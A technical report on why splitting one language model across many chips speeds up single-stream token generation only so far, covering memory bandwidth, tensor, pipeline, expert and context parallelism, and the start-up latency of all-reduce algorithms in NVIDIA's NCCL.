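# Interconnect and data-movement limits on speeding up one AI model by splitting it across many chips

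## Why use many chips to produce one token?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of a word. At each step, the program uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, and appends it to the text. Most of the chips that run these models are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large model usually runs on several of them at once.

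One reason is that a large model may not fit in one chip's memory. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, while the H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, has 80 GB of memory. Before language models, a data centre usually ran a trained model on a single chip, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

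The other reason is speed. Even when a model fits on one chip, eight chips that share the work can produce each token sooner. The speedup depends on how each chip spends its time between one token and the next.

### How a model gets from one token to the next

The model represents a token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights that hardware researchers often use for comparisons. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies the vector by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and uses the resulting scores to compute a weighted sum of those tokens' values. The feed-forward block then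 multiplies the vector by larger matrices, which hold most of the model's weights. In the small model Mistral 7B, they hold 5.6 of the 7.1 billion weights, according to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a programmer's blog post on the limits of generation speed. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and the model cannot start on token 101 until it has produced token 100, because token 100 is part of the input.

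Unlike output tokens, the prompt's tokens all exist from the start, so the model processes them together, and each weight read from memory serves hundreds or thousands of tokens. This phase is called prefill. The chip's arithmetic usually limits its speed, and it accounts for much of the delay before the first word of an answer. In the next phase, decode, the model generates its output token by token. Operators often run the two phases on separate servers. Single-stream speed is the number of tokens per second that one request receives during decode. Its inverse is per-token latency, the time between one token and the next.

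### What the chip reads for each token

For each token, decode performs only one multiplication and one addition per weight. Based on the figures in *LLM inference speed of light*, an H100 can perform about 590 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, but decode for a single user needs only two. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and memory read speed limits decode speed.

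The chip's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips beside the processor. The processor also has a small amount of much faster memory, called SRAM. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the H100's on-chip cache as 50 MB, but a single layer of a 70-billion-weight model takes nearly 900 MB at one byte per weight. By the time the last layer has run, newer data has pushed the first layer's weights out of the cache, so the chip has to read them from HBM again for the next token.

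Newer chips have the same split between large memory and fast memory. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM at 19.2 TB/s for its current Rubin GPU, and 500 MB at 150 TB/s for the Groq 3, a chip that relies on SRAM. The Groq 3 has almost eight times the bandwidth but less than a five-hundredth of the capacity, so holding 70 GB of weights would take 140 of them.

Weights are not the only traffic. Attention needs the keys and values of every earlier token, and it would be wasteful to compute them afresh at each step, so the server stores them in a KV cache and reads the cache back for each new token. With 16-bit numbers, its size in bytes for one request is

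2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

The first 2 counts keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes per number. The heads are parallel copies of the attention step that work with shorter vectors, and the head dimension is the length of those vectors. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate a cache of 1.3 GB at a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a proposal to stream weights to chips over optical fibre, estimates that weights make up 90 to 99% of memory traffic when few users share the chip. That range is consistent with short contexts, but at 128,000 tokens the cache would make up more than a third of the traffic for a 70 GB model.

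When a mixture-of-experts model serves a single user, the chips have to read from memory only the weights that each token uses. The model's feed-forward blocks consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion of them for any one token.

### The limit on one chip

Take a dense model, one without experts, that has 70 billion weights at one byte each, and ignore the KV cache. An H100 reads its HBM at about 3.3 TB/s, so each token takes

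70 GB ÷ 3.3 TB/s ≈ 21 ms

which is about 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for the same token would take roughly 0.07 ms. A chip with three times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate text no faster.

Real chips fall short even of this figure. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA GPUs, with one user at a time. On the L4, a cheap card with slow memory, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81% of the speed that memory bandwidth would allow, but on the H100 it reached only 27%. Part of the gap comes from the host processor, which has to launch each of the many small programs that make up a layer. When Chen recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it as a unit, the L4's speed hardly changed, while the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast, which is still only about a third of its limit.

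A 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight should come closer, because reading its weights takes more than four times as long as reading those of Chen's 16-bit models, but it has less than three times as many layers to launch.

*LLM inference speed of light* reports the same tendency. Its author's program reached about 90% of the limit with Mistral 7B on a consumer GPU. The H100 was harder to saturate, and large dense models got closer to the peak. So 47 tokens per second is a ceiling for this chip, and carefully written software can get fairly close to it.

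### One user's speed and everyone's

A server can read each weight once and apply it to the tokens of many users before it moves on to the next. The number of requests it processes together is the batch size. In Erdil's simplest model, the time for one step is the larger of two quantities:

- the time to read the weights, which does not depend on the batch size
- the time for the arithmetic, which grows in proportion to it

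On an H100 with 8-bit weights, the two are equal at a batch of about 300. Up to that point, extra users add to the total output (the throughput) without slowing the others. But each user gets at most 47 tokens per second, the same speed a single user would get with the chip to themselves.

The KV cache reduces the benefit of batching somewhat, because users share the weights but each has a separate cache. On one H100, 70 GB of weights leave 10 GB free, enough for seven users with contexts of 4,000 tokens. Each step then reads about 79 GB, compared with 71 GB for a single user. Each user's speed falls from 46 to about 42 tokens per second, while the total rises from 46 to about 290. In mixture-of-experts models, larger batches also read more of the weights, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token picks two of eight experts at random, a batch of eight requests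 uses about 90% of them.

The trade-off between total output and speed per user becomes steeper with more chips. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled Llama 3 70B on eight chips with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth each, assuming very fast communication between them. A single user with a 4,000-token context would get 486 tokens per second. If the operator instead filled the memory with roughly 1,100 users, total output would rise about a hundredfold, to 48,000 tokens per second, but each user's speed would fall by a factor of about eleven, to 43 tokens per second.

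Companies already charge more for a faster point on this curve. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 52.8 tokens per second. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same models up to 2.5 times as fast. On Claude Fable 5.2, it costs $80 per million output tokens, double the standard $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement.

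### Who needs a faster stream

People read about 4 to 7 tokens per second, according to *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), so even 47 tokens per second is more than enough for a chatbot. Reasoning models and agents benefit from higher speeds because the user waits for all the tokens they generate, most of which no human reads. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent calls a model repeatedly as it uses tools and reacts to the results.

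*Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent session as tens of rounds of 100 to 1,000 tokens each. A session of 20 rounds at 500 tokens each generates 10,000 tokens, which takes about three and a half minutes at 47 tokens per second and under half a minute at 377.

Lian and colleagues themselves draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that an operator running hundreds of agents in parallel cares about total output, and that limits on delay waste capacity. On eight GPUs with 64,000-token contexts, their tightest setting cut total output from 5,130 to 2,050 tokens per second. That setting limited the wait for the first token, so the experiment does not measure how much total output is lost by making each stream faster, but their general point still holds. Anthropic similarly recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and fast mode for live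 debugging and tight deadlines. Speed is worth paying for when somebody is waiting on one particular chain of steps, because running more chains alongside it does not finish that one any earlier.

### Dividing the read among chips

Splitting the weights across chips gets past the one-chip limit because each chip has less to read. If eight H100s each hold an eighth of every weight matrix, each reads 8.75 GB per token, in parallel with the others. If reading weights were the only delay, a token would take about 2.7 ms, and the stream would run at about 377 tokens per second.

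The chips also lose time combining their partial results many times per token, and Taneja and colleagues list launch delays, delays within each chip and memory that runs below its rated speed. The rest of this report is about the gap between real systems and the ideal 377.

Splitting the matrices is one of four main ways to use several chips, which Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, name as follows:

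- Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across chips that work on the same token at once, as in the example above (TP8 means eight chips).
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which a token passes through in turn.
- Expert parallelism places different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.
- Data parallelism runs full copies of the model on different inputs, which serves more users but speeds up none of them.

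Two kinds of link connect the chips. Scale-up links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, are the fastest available and connect a limited group of chips called the scale-up domain, which has eight GPUs in a standard H100 server and 72 in NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin rack. The wider data-centre network connects these groups. According to Erdil, an H100 can transfer 450 GB/s in each direction over NVLink and 50 GB/s over the network, while it reads its own memory at 3,300 GB/s. But the messages in decode are small, and Ma and Patterson point out that when messages are small and frequent, the delay of each one matters more than bandwidth.

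## Which ways of splitting a model speed up a single stream?

Splitting a model speeds up a single request only if several chips read weights for the same token at the same time. Tensor parallelism does this throughout each layer, expert parallelism does it for part of the layer, and pipeline parallelism does not do it.

### One token through one layer

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) introduced the standard way to split a transformer layer across chips. The method was designed for training, but it works the same way in decode.

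The feed-forward block multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function f to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. In Llama 3 70B, x has 8,192 numbers, A expands it to 28,672, and B brings it back to 8,192. (Llama has two matrices of A's shape side by side, and the same cut works for both.)

If eight chips divided A by rows, each chip would multiply an eighth of x by its rows and get a partial sum for each of the 28,672 outputs. Because f is nonlinear, f(a + b) differs from f(a) + f(b), so the chips would have to add their partial sums before any of them could apply f.

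Cutting A by columns avoids that exchange. Each chip takes the whole of x, computes 3,584 of the outputs completely, and applies f to them on its own. If the chips cut B by rows, those 3,584 numbers are exactly the inputs that each chip's share of B needs. The chip's result has the full length of 8,192, but it is only one of eight terms in a sum:

output = f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂ + … + f(xA₈)B₈

An all-reduce adds the eight vectors and gives every chip the total.

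The attention block is split in the same way, by heads instead of columns. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads, which share eight key-value heads, so each of eight chips takes eight query heads and one key-value head. Each chip computes the queries, keys and values for its heads, stores the KV cache only for its own key-value head, and runs attention without exchanging data with the other chips. The output matrix is split by rows, which again leaves partial sums and requires an all-reduce.

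That makes two all-reduces per layer, or 160 per token for an 80-layer model. Each one is a barrier, because the chips need the complete vector before they can multiply it by the next matrix. If eight H100s spent only the ideal 2.7 ms per token reading weights, they would reach a barrier every 17 microseconds.

Extra chips shrink each chip's share of the weights, but not the vector that it contributes to the sum. That vector still has 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at 16 bits each. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, give the time to move the data for one feed-forward block as

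2 × tokens × vector length ÷ link bandwidth

with no term for the number of chips.

### Cutting in both directions

Pope and colleagues also describe a layout in which the data per chip does shrink. Instead of long strips, each chip holds a roughly square block of the matrix. With 64 chips and a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, a cut in one direction gives strips of 1,024 by 64, while a cut into 4 parts one way and 16 the other gives blocks of 256 by 256. The time to move the data becomes

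8 × tokens × vector length ÷ (√chips × link bandwidth)

which equals the simpler layout's time at 16 chips and is half of it at 64.

The price is more exchanges. A chip with a square block has only some of the inputs and computes only some of the outputs, so every matrix multiplication leaves partial sums. Erdil therefore counts four reductions per layer, one for each multiplication that has to wait for the one before:

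- the queries, keys and values, which the chips can compute together
- the attention block's output matrix
- the feed-forward block's expanding matrix
- the feed-forward block's contracting matrix

Erdil notes that fewer are enough when the number of GPUs is small, because the one-directional cut then works well.

For a single stream, the saving in data hardly matters. NVLink's 450 GB/s would move 16 KB in about 0.04 microseconds, far less than the fixed delay of any exchange. A single stream can still gain from smaller groups. In Pope and colleagues' 64-chip example, each exchange involves 4 or 16 chips instead of all 64. But there are twice as many exchanges, so whether this saves time overall depends on how the delay grows with group size.

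### Why a pipeline does not help a lone token

Under pipeline parallelism, eight H100s would each hold ten of the 80 layers. Each chip reads 8.75 GB, as under tensor parallelism, which takes about 2.7 ms. But each chip must wait for the previous one to finish, so the eight reads add up to 21 ms, the same as on one chip. The seven transfers between chips add more time. The pipeline cannot start on the next token early, because that token's input is the last chip's output, so seven of the eight chips are idle at any moment.

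Additional requests can use the idle chips. While one request is in layers 11 to 20, another can be in layers 1 to 10. Davies and colleagues therefore treat pipelining as a way to raise a system's total output that does not reduce latency for an individual user.

It also frees memory for KV caches. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per weight on four AMD chips with 256 GB each. Running two copies of the model, each as a pipeline of two chips, leaves 53.5 GB per chip for KV caches. Running one copy as a pipeline of four chips leaves 155 GB per chip, 2.9 times as much. Tensor parallelism over four chips leaves the same amount, because each chip also holds a quarter of the weights.

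Pipelining does reduce communication. A token crosses from chip to chip seven times in an eight-stage pipeline, compared with 160 all-reduces under tensor parallelism, and each transfer takes less time than an all-reduce. Operators have therefore traditionally used tensor parallelism inside a server and pipelines between servers, where links are slower. Erdil leaves pipelines out of the basic model, arguing that separate copies usually serve many users better unless memory is short, as it is on SRAM-based chips.

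### A test on two desktop machines

Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*. They used 200-gigabit Ethernet to link two small machines of NVIDIA's DGX Spark design, each with one GPU and 128 GB of memory. In runs that ended in November 2026, they measured 13 checkpoints (seven models, some at several precisions) on one machine, on two with tensor parallelism, and on two with a pipeline.

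With one request at a time, tensor parallelism cut the time between tokens to between 0.52 and 0.73 of the single machine's. Perfect splitting would have given 0.50. The pipeline's times were 0.99 to 1.03 of the single machine's, so it gained nothing worth having. Some of the results, in milliseconds per token:

| Model | One machine | Two, tensor parallelism | Two, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 72 | 38 | 73 |
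| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 41 | 22 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16-bit | 229 | 123 | 233 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4-bit (mixture of experts) | 28 | 18 | 28 |

Models that read less per token gained less from the second machine, because their reads take less time while the number of all-reduces stays the same. Dense models ran in 0.52–0.58 of their single-machine time, compared with 0.60–0.73 for mixture-of-experts models, which read only a few experts per token. Quantizing Llama from 16 bits to 4 worsened its ratio from 0.52 to 0.58.

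An earlier round of tests in July shows how much the link affects speed. The machines communicated over TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, and an all-reduce of 8 KB took 143 microseconds. In November they used RDMA, which lets network cards transfer data with much less work by the operating system, and the same all-reduce took 27 microseconds. Llama 3.1 8B needs 64 all-reduces per token, so their estimated total time per token fell from 9.1 to 1.7 ms.

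The measured time per token for the 4-bit version fell by 10 ms between the two rounds. So two machines must have needed about 25 ms per token under TCP, hardly less than the 26 ms for one machine. The software and cabling also changed between the rounds, so the protocol may not account for the whole difference.

Tensor parallelism suits these machines because their memory is slow. At 273 GB/s, reading half of the 16-bit Llama takes about 29 ms, far longer than the 1.7 ms spent on communication. Two H100s would each read their half in 2.4 ms. If their all-reduces were as slow as the desktop machines', a token would take about 4.2 ms, compared with 4.9 ms on a single H100.

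The pipeline did raise peak total output by a median factor of 1.39, less than the 1.59 from tensor parallelism. It also cut the wait for the first token by about a third on prompts of 8,192 tokens, because the second machine could work on one part of the prompt while the first machine processed the next.

Bhimani and colleagues calculated from the single-machine results that the simplest arrangement, two independent copies of the model, would produce more total output than tensor parallelism on 11 of the 13 checkpoints at 64 simultaneous requests. At eight requests, tensor parallelism had the higher total output on 10.

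### Sending tokens to experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router scores the experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' outputs, weighted by their scores. Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole on one chip.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the two exchanges that placing experts on different chips requires in each layer. In the dispatch step, each chip sends its tokens' vectors to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Those chips run the experts and return the results in the combine step. Both steps are all-to-alls, collectives in which every chip may send different data to every other chip. Attention is usually data-parallel, meaning each chip handles attention for its own requests and holds a full copy of the attention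 weights.

This works well with hundreds of requests, because each chip runs attention for a fraction of them and each expert processes a whole group of tokens with a single read of its weights. A lone request leaves most of the hardware unused. One chip reads all the attention weights and runs all of the request's attention while the rest sit idle. The chosen experts run on several chips at once, but each of those chips has to read all the weights of at least one expert, and chips without a chosen expert contribute nothing.

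In *Moebius*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared tensor and expert parallelism by running Qwen3-235B, an open mixture-of-experts model, on eight H200 GPUs with batches of 8 to 2,048 requests. Tensor parallelism was 1.5 times as fast as expert parallelism at small batches, but expert parallelism was 1.5 times as fast at large ones. Their speeds were equal somewhere between 128 and 256 requests. Layouts that used one method for attention and the other for the experts were never the fastest.

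Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the crossover. First, an all-reduce carries the vectors of the whole batch, so it slows down as the batch grows, while an all-to-all carries only the data for the chosen experts but has a high minimum delay. Second, every chip processes every token under tensor parallelism, while under expert parallelism each of eight chips processes about an eighth as many. When they replayed a bursty stream of requests, tensor parallelism took 37 ms per token during quiet periods and expert parallelism took 52 ms.

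Large deployments can hide much of the exchange time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a schedule that overlaps dispatch and combine with the experts' arithmetic, so that computation remains the main bottleneck. This only works if the chips have other work to do during an exchange, and they have very little when processing a single token.

DeepSeek's best-known estimate of the limit also assumes a busy system. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) estimates 242 microseconds per layer when each device handles about 32 tokens. Over 61 layers, that is 14.76 ms per token, or 67 tokens per second. On the faster links of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are calculated from the volume of data and the bandwidth of the links. Processing one token at a time involves sending far less data, so the delay of each exchange becomes the limit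 instead.

### Sixteen chips and one request

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, worked out that case for both methods, using a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 H20 GPUs in two servers. The model has 671 billion weights at one byte each and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Of its 61 layers, 58 have experts, and each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each of those layers. NVIDIA made the H20 to comply with US export rules. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, at 4 TB/s.

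| | Tensor parallelism | Expert parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to read | 2.4 GB, 0.6 ms | 19.3 GB, 4.8 ms |
| Exchanges | 122 × 33 µs = 4.0 ms | 116 × 60 µs = 7.0 ms |
| Minimum time per token | 4.9 ms | 11.8 ms |
| Maximum speed | 205 tokens per second | 85 tokens per second |

Smaller items, such as reading the KV cache, make up the rest of the 4.9 ms. Expert parallelism takes longer both to read weights and to communicate. The chip that runs attention has to read about 18 GB of weights that every chip holds in full, and each exchange takes almost twice as long as an all-reduce. On average, a token's eight experts sit on only six or seven of the 16 chips.

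These speeds are calculated bounds, but Liu measured the delays of 33 and 60 microseconds on such a cluster. An all-reduce of a small message took 33 microseconds both within a server and between the two servers. If the cable and switches had caused the delay, the longer route should have been slower. Liu concludes that most of the time goes to launching the operation through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Recording the launches once and replaying them, as Chen did on a single chip, cuts the delay to about 10 microseconds.

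If each all-reduce took 10 microseconds, the 122 all-reduces would take 1.2 ms, and the bound for tensor parallelism would rise from 205 to roughly 480 tokens per second. The bound of 205 tokens per second is therefore mainly due to software. More chips would do little to raise it, because reading the weights takes only 0.6 of the 4.9 ms. Expert parallelism has less to gain from better software. Even if each exchange took only the 30 microseconds that Liu estimates for transport alone, the 4.8 ms spent reading weights would keep it near 120 tokens per second.

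The ranking reverses with many users. At contexts of 8,192 tokens, the tensor-parallel layout has room for about 70 requests at once, compared with about 644 for the expert-parallel layout, because tensor parallelism cannot divide this model's KV cache.

### Splitting the KV cache

Tensor parallelism divides the cache by key-value heads, so once each chip has only one head, adding chips no longer reduces how much cache each one stores and reads. Llama 3 70B has eight key-value heads, so on 16 chips, two chips must store and read each head's cache.

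DeepSeek's models reach that point immediately. They use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which shrinks the cache by compressing each token's keys and values into one short vector that all the heads share. Every head needs the whole vector, as *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) explains for GLM-5.3, another model with MLA, so each chip keeps a complete copy of the cache. By Liu's figure of 70 KB per token, a context of 500,000 tokens takes up 35 GB. If attention reads all of it, an H20 takes almost 9 ms per token just to read the cache, however many chips share the weights.

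The alternative, context parallelism, is to divide the cache by position in the text. Bhatia, More and colleagues (2025), in *Helix Parallelism*, a design from NVIDIA, give each chip a slice of the earlier tokens. Attention is a weighted average of those tokens' values, so the chips can calculate it in pieces. Chip i computes the average oᵢ over its own slice, along with the sum Zᵢ of the unnormalised weights. The exact result for the whole context is

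o = (Z₁o₁ + Z₂o₂ + …) ÷ (Z₁ + Z₂ + …)

One all-to-all per layer is enough to merge the pieces, and the amount of data it carries does not depend on context length. The same chips then switch to tensor parallelism for the attention output matrix and the feed-forward block, with the option of adding expert parallelism for the latter. One drawback is that chips with different slices of the cache repeat some of the computation of queries, keys and values, and read the same weights to do it.

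Bhatia and colleagues simulated up to 64 GPUs of a GB200 NVL72 with contexts of a million tokens. Compared with the best existing layouts, Helix raised the highest speed per user by a factor of up to 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1, which uses MLA, and by a factor of 1.13 for Llama 405B. The smaller gain for Llama is expected because its eight key-value heads already let tensor parallelism divide the cache eight ways. Some of Helix's benefit depends on having several users, because it merges one request's results while computing attention for the next. Without that overlap, speed per user fell by up to 12%.

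For a dense model, the merge raises the number of exchanges per layer from two to three: one to combine the slices of the context, one after the attention output matrix and one after the feed-forward block. Davies and colleagues assume the same three in their limit study, so Llama 3 70B needs 240 exchanges per token instead of 160.

At short contexts there is little cache to divide, so the extra exchange between chips is hard to justify. During decode, the serving system in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) divides the cache over eight chips only for requests with at least 256,000 tokens of context, whose cache may not fit on one chip. For shorter requests, it uses data-parallel attention and expert parallelism.

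## What determines how long an all-reduce takes?

Llama 3 70B needs 160 all-reduces per token, so each microsecond per all-reduce adds 0.16 ms to the time per token. Eight H100s ideally take 2.7 ms per token to read the weights, so each of those microseconds adds about 6%. The 10 to 33 microseconds in Liu's estimates would add between 1.6 and 5.3 ms.

### A fixed cost and a cost per byte

Engineers usually estimate the time to send a message as the sum of two terms:

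time = start-up time + bytes ÷ bandwidth

The start-up time is the same for one byte as for a gigabyte. Supercomputing researchers call this formula the Hockney model. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) applies it to tensor parallelism.

During decode for a single user, each chip contributes one vector to the all-reduce. In a model with a width of 16,384, such as Llama 3.1 405B, that vector is about 32 KB at 16 bits per number. An H100 could send it in about 0.07 microseconds at NVLink's 450 GB/s. The whole all-reduce takes microseconds even with the best current software, and the first term accounts for nearly all of that time. Either doubling the bandwidth or sending the numbers at 8 bits instead of 16 would save less than 0.04 microseconds.

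In prefill, by contrast, the start-up time hardly matters. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the same model's vectors total 134 MB and take 0.3 ms to send. Decode with many users falls in between. Erdil calculates that 100 requests in a model of width 10,000 add about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce on eight H100s, assuming NCCL's low-latency mode, which reaches only 112 GB/s.

Researchers differ on how the start-up time grows with the number of chips. Mirzaei and Mitra multiply it by the number of chips minus one, so for a group of eight it is counted seven times. *KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of language-model serving, counts it once per all-reduce and lets it grow only weakly with the size of the group, which closely fits measured NCCL times. The actual growth depends on how the chips add up their vectors.

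### Five ways to add up the vectors

In a ring all-reduce, each of R chips cuts its vector into R pieces. At every step, each chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on at the next step. After R − 1 steps, each chip has the complete total for one piece. Another R − 1 steps carry these totals around the ring until every chip has all of them. The whole operation takes 2(R − 1) steps, or 14 for eight chips, and no step can start before the previous one has finished.

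In a tree, the outermost chips send their whole vectors to a parent, which adds its own and sends the sum further up. The chip at the root ends up with the total and sends it back down. For R chips, this takes about 2 log₂ R hops, which is 6 for eight chips and 12 for 64. A ring of 64 chips would need 126. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied NCCL's source code in *Demystifying NCCL* and found that its tree branches only between servers. Inside a server, NCCL links the GPUs in a simple chain, so a tree over eight GPUs in one server needs seven hops up and seven down, as many as a ring.

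The one-shot method needs a direct path between every pair of chips, which a switch can provide. Every chip sends its whole vector to all the others at once, then adds up all the vectors. This takes one round, but each chip has to send R − 1 copies. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the time also depends on which chip starts the transfer. If a chip reads from its peers, its request has to reach them before the data can travel back. If the peers write to the chip instead, the trip takes half as long, but the chip needs spare memory for the incoming data.

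The two-shot method makes each chip responsible for one piece of the vector. In the first round, every chip sends its values for each piece to the chip responsible for that piece, which adds them up. In the second, each chip sends its finished piece to all the others. Each chip sends as much data as it would in a ring, but always in two rounds, regardless of the number of chips. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* describes a version in which each chip sends its finished piece once and the switch copies it to the others. NVIDIA reports that this version is up to three times as fast as a ring.

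The switch can also do the adding, a feature that NVIDIA calls NVLink SHARP. A GPU issues a special load instruction for its piece of the vector. The switch forwards the request to all the GPUs, adds up their replies and returns the sum. The GPU sends this sum back to the switch, which copies it to all the GPUs.

Jiang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network*, criticize the detour in the last step, where the switch already has the sum but has to return it to the GPU that issued the load instruction. They count 12 trips between GPU and switch for a complete all-reduce, eight for the data and four to check that all GPUs are ready. In their proposed design, the switch starts the operation itself, which reduces the total to six trips. In simulations of eight GPUs, this made small all-reduces up to 1.8 times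 as fast.

The table compares the methods for eight chips and the 16 KB vector of Llama 3 70B.

| Method | Rounds, one after another | Most data that any chip sends |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 14 | 28 KB |
| Tree with two branches per chip | 6 | 48 KB |
| One-shot | 1 | 112 KB |
| Two-shot | 2 | 28 KB |
| Two-shot, with the switch adding and copying | 2 | 18 KB |

Even 112 KB takes about 0.25 microseconds over NVLink. A second round adds at least 0.5 microseconds, so by the simple timing model, one-shot should be faster than plain two-shot on eight chips until the vectors reach roughly 40 KB, or two to three tokens of Llama 3 70B.

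In practice, two-shot becomes the faster method earlier. On H200s with 8 KB messages, Taneja and colleagues found that one-shot was faster for two GPUs, but two-shot was faster for four and eight. Much of the difference is probably because the switch did the adding in their two-shot version, which left each GPU far fewer numbers to fetch and sum. Bandwidth can't explain the difference, because sending seven copies of 8 KB takes only about 0.13 microseconds.

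For large messages, the amount of data sent determines the time, and one-shot is the slowest method. No NVLink switch connects every pair of chips across servers, so all-reduces between servers usually use rings or trees. Hu and colleagues timed both on 16 nodes of a Swiss supercomputer and found that trees were faster for small messages and rings for large ones.

### The estimate in NVIDIA's library

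NCCL chooses among algorithms with the help of an internal cost model. From its source code, Erdil derived an approximate start-up time for an all-reduce over a tree:

6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (GPUs per node − 1) + 10 µs × log₂(number of nodes)

A node here is one server. The formula's coefficients come from constants in the same source code, which the machine-learning library PyTorch also lists in its file *comm_analysis.py*. The constants are 0.6 microseconds for a step over NVLink and 5 microseconds for a step of a tree over the network. The formula doubles both because the data travels up the tree and down again.

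For eight GPUs in one node, the formula gives

6.8 + 1.2 × 7 + 10 × 0 = 15.2 µs

and for 64 GPUs in eight nodes

6.8 + 1.2 × 7 + 10 × 3 = 45.2 µs

The 160 all-reduces per token would take 2.4 ms on eight GPUs and 7.2 ms on 64. The 64 GPUs would spend longer on communication alone than the eight would on communication and reading weights combined. Based on PyTorch's constants, a ring all-reduce would take 15.0 microseconds in one server, about the same as a tree, but about 160 microseconds across eight servers, which is slower than the tree.

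The formula is reasonably accurate for the software it describes. For four GPUs it gives 10.4 microseconds, and Shen and colleagues measured 11.0 for NCCL's ring on four GB200s. Their own program took 2.37 microseconds on the same GPUs, about a third of the formula's 6.8-microsecond base term.

NVIDIA has been replacing the older programs too. Its *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27* reports that programs that give buffers the same address on every GPU have up to nine times lower latency for small messages. *NCCL Release 2.31.2* describes a later version with a new cost model that covers both the older and newer programs.

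The formula also works poorly for racks in which NVLink connects all the GPUs. If 64 GPUs in such a rack count as one node, the formula gives 82 microseconds, almost twice the time for eight separate servers, because it assumes the data passes along a chain of 64 GPUs. The GPUs don't need a chain because they can all reach each other through a switch.

### Where the microseconds go

Part of the start-up time passes before any data moves. Traditionally, the host processor launches each all-reduce as a separate program on every GPU. Mirzaei and Mitra attribute the start-up time mainly to these launches and to synchronisation. Liu found that replaying recorded launches removes much of this time. Software can also merge the whole pass through the model into one long-running program. NVIDIA says that since version 2.28, NCCL has also let a program already running on a GPU start transfers itself.

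The GPUs also have to synchronize. A GPU must not read a peer's partial result before the peer has finished writing it, or overwrite its own result while a peer is still reading it. To prevent this, there is usually a barrier before and after the exchange, at which every GPU sends a flag to all the others and waits for theirs. Shen and colleagues measured more than a microsecond per barrier on GB200s. Most of this time goes into exchanging flags rather than waiting for a slow GPU. Taneja and colleagues observed that GPUs stay closely in step after the first all-reduce of a token, because they run identical programs on equal shares of the work.

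Shen and colleagues' program has no separate barriers. One way to avoid them is to pack a flag into the same write as the data, so that the receiver can check the flag to see whether the data has arrived. NCCL has long done this in its low-latency mode. The flags take up half the bandwidth, which is a small loss for a 16 KB message. Another way is to fill the receiving buffer beforehand with a value that never occurs in a valid result, and wait for it to change.

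The GPUs alternate between two buffers to avoid overwriting data that a peer still needs. A GPU can reuse the first buffer once it has received its peers' data for the second, because the peers send that data only after they have finished with the first.

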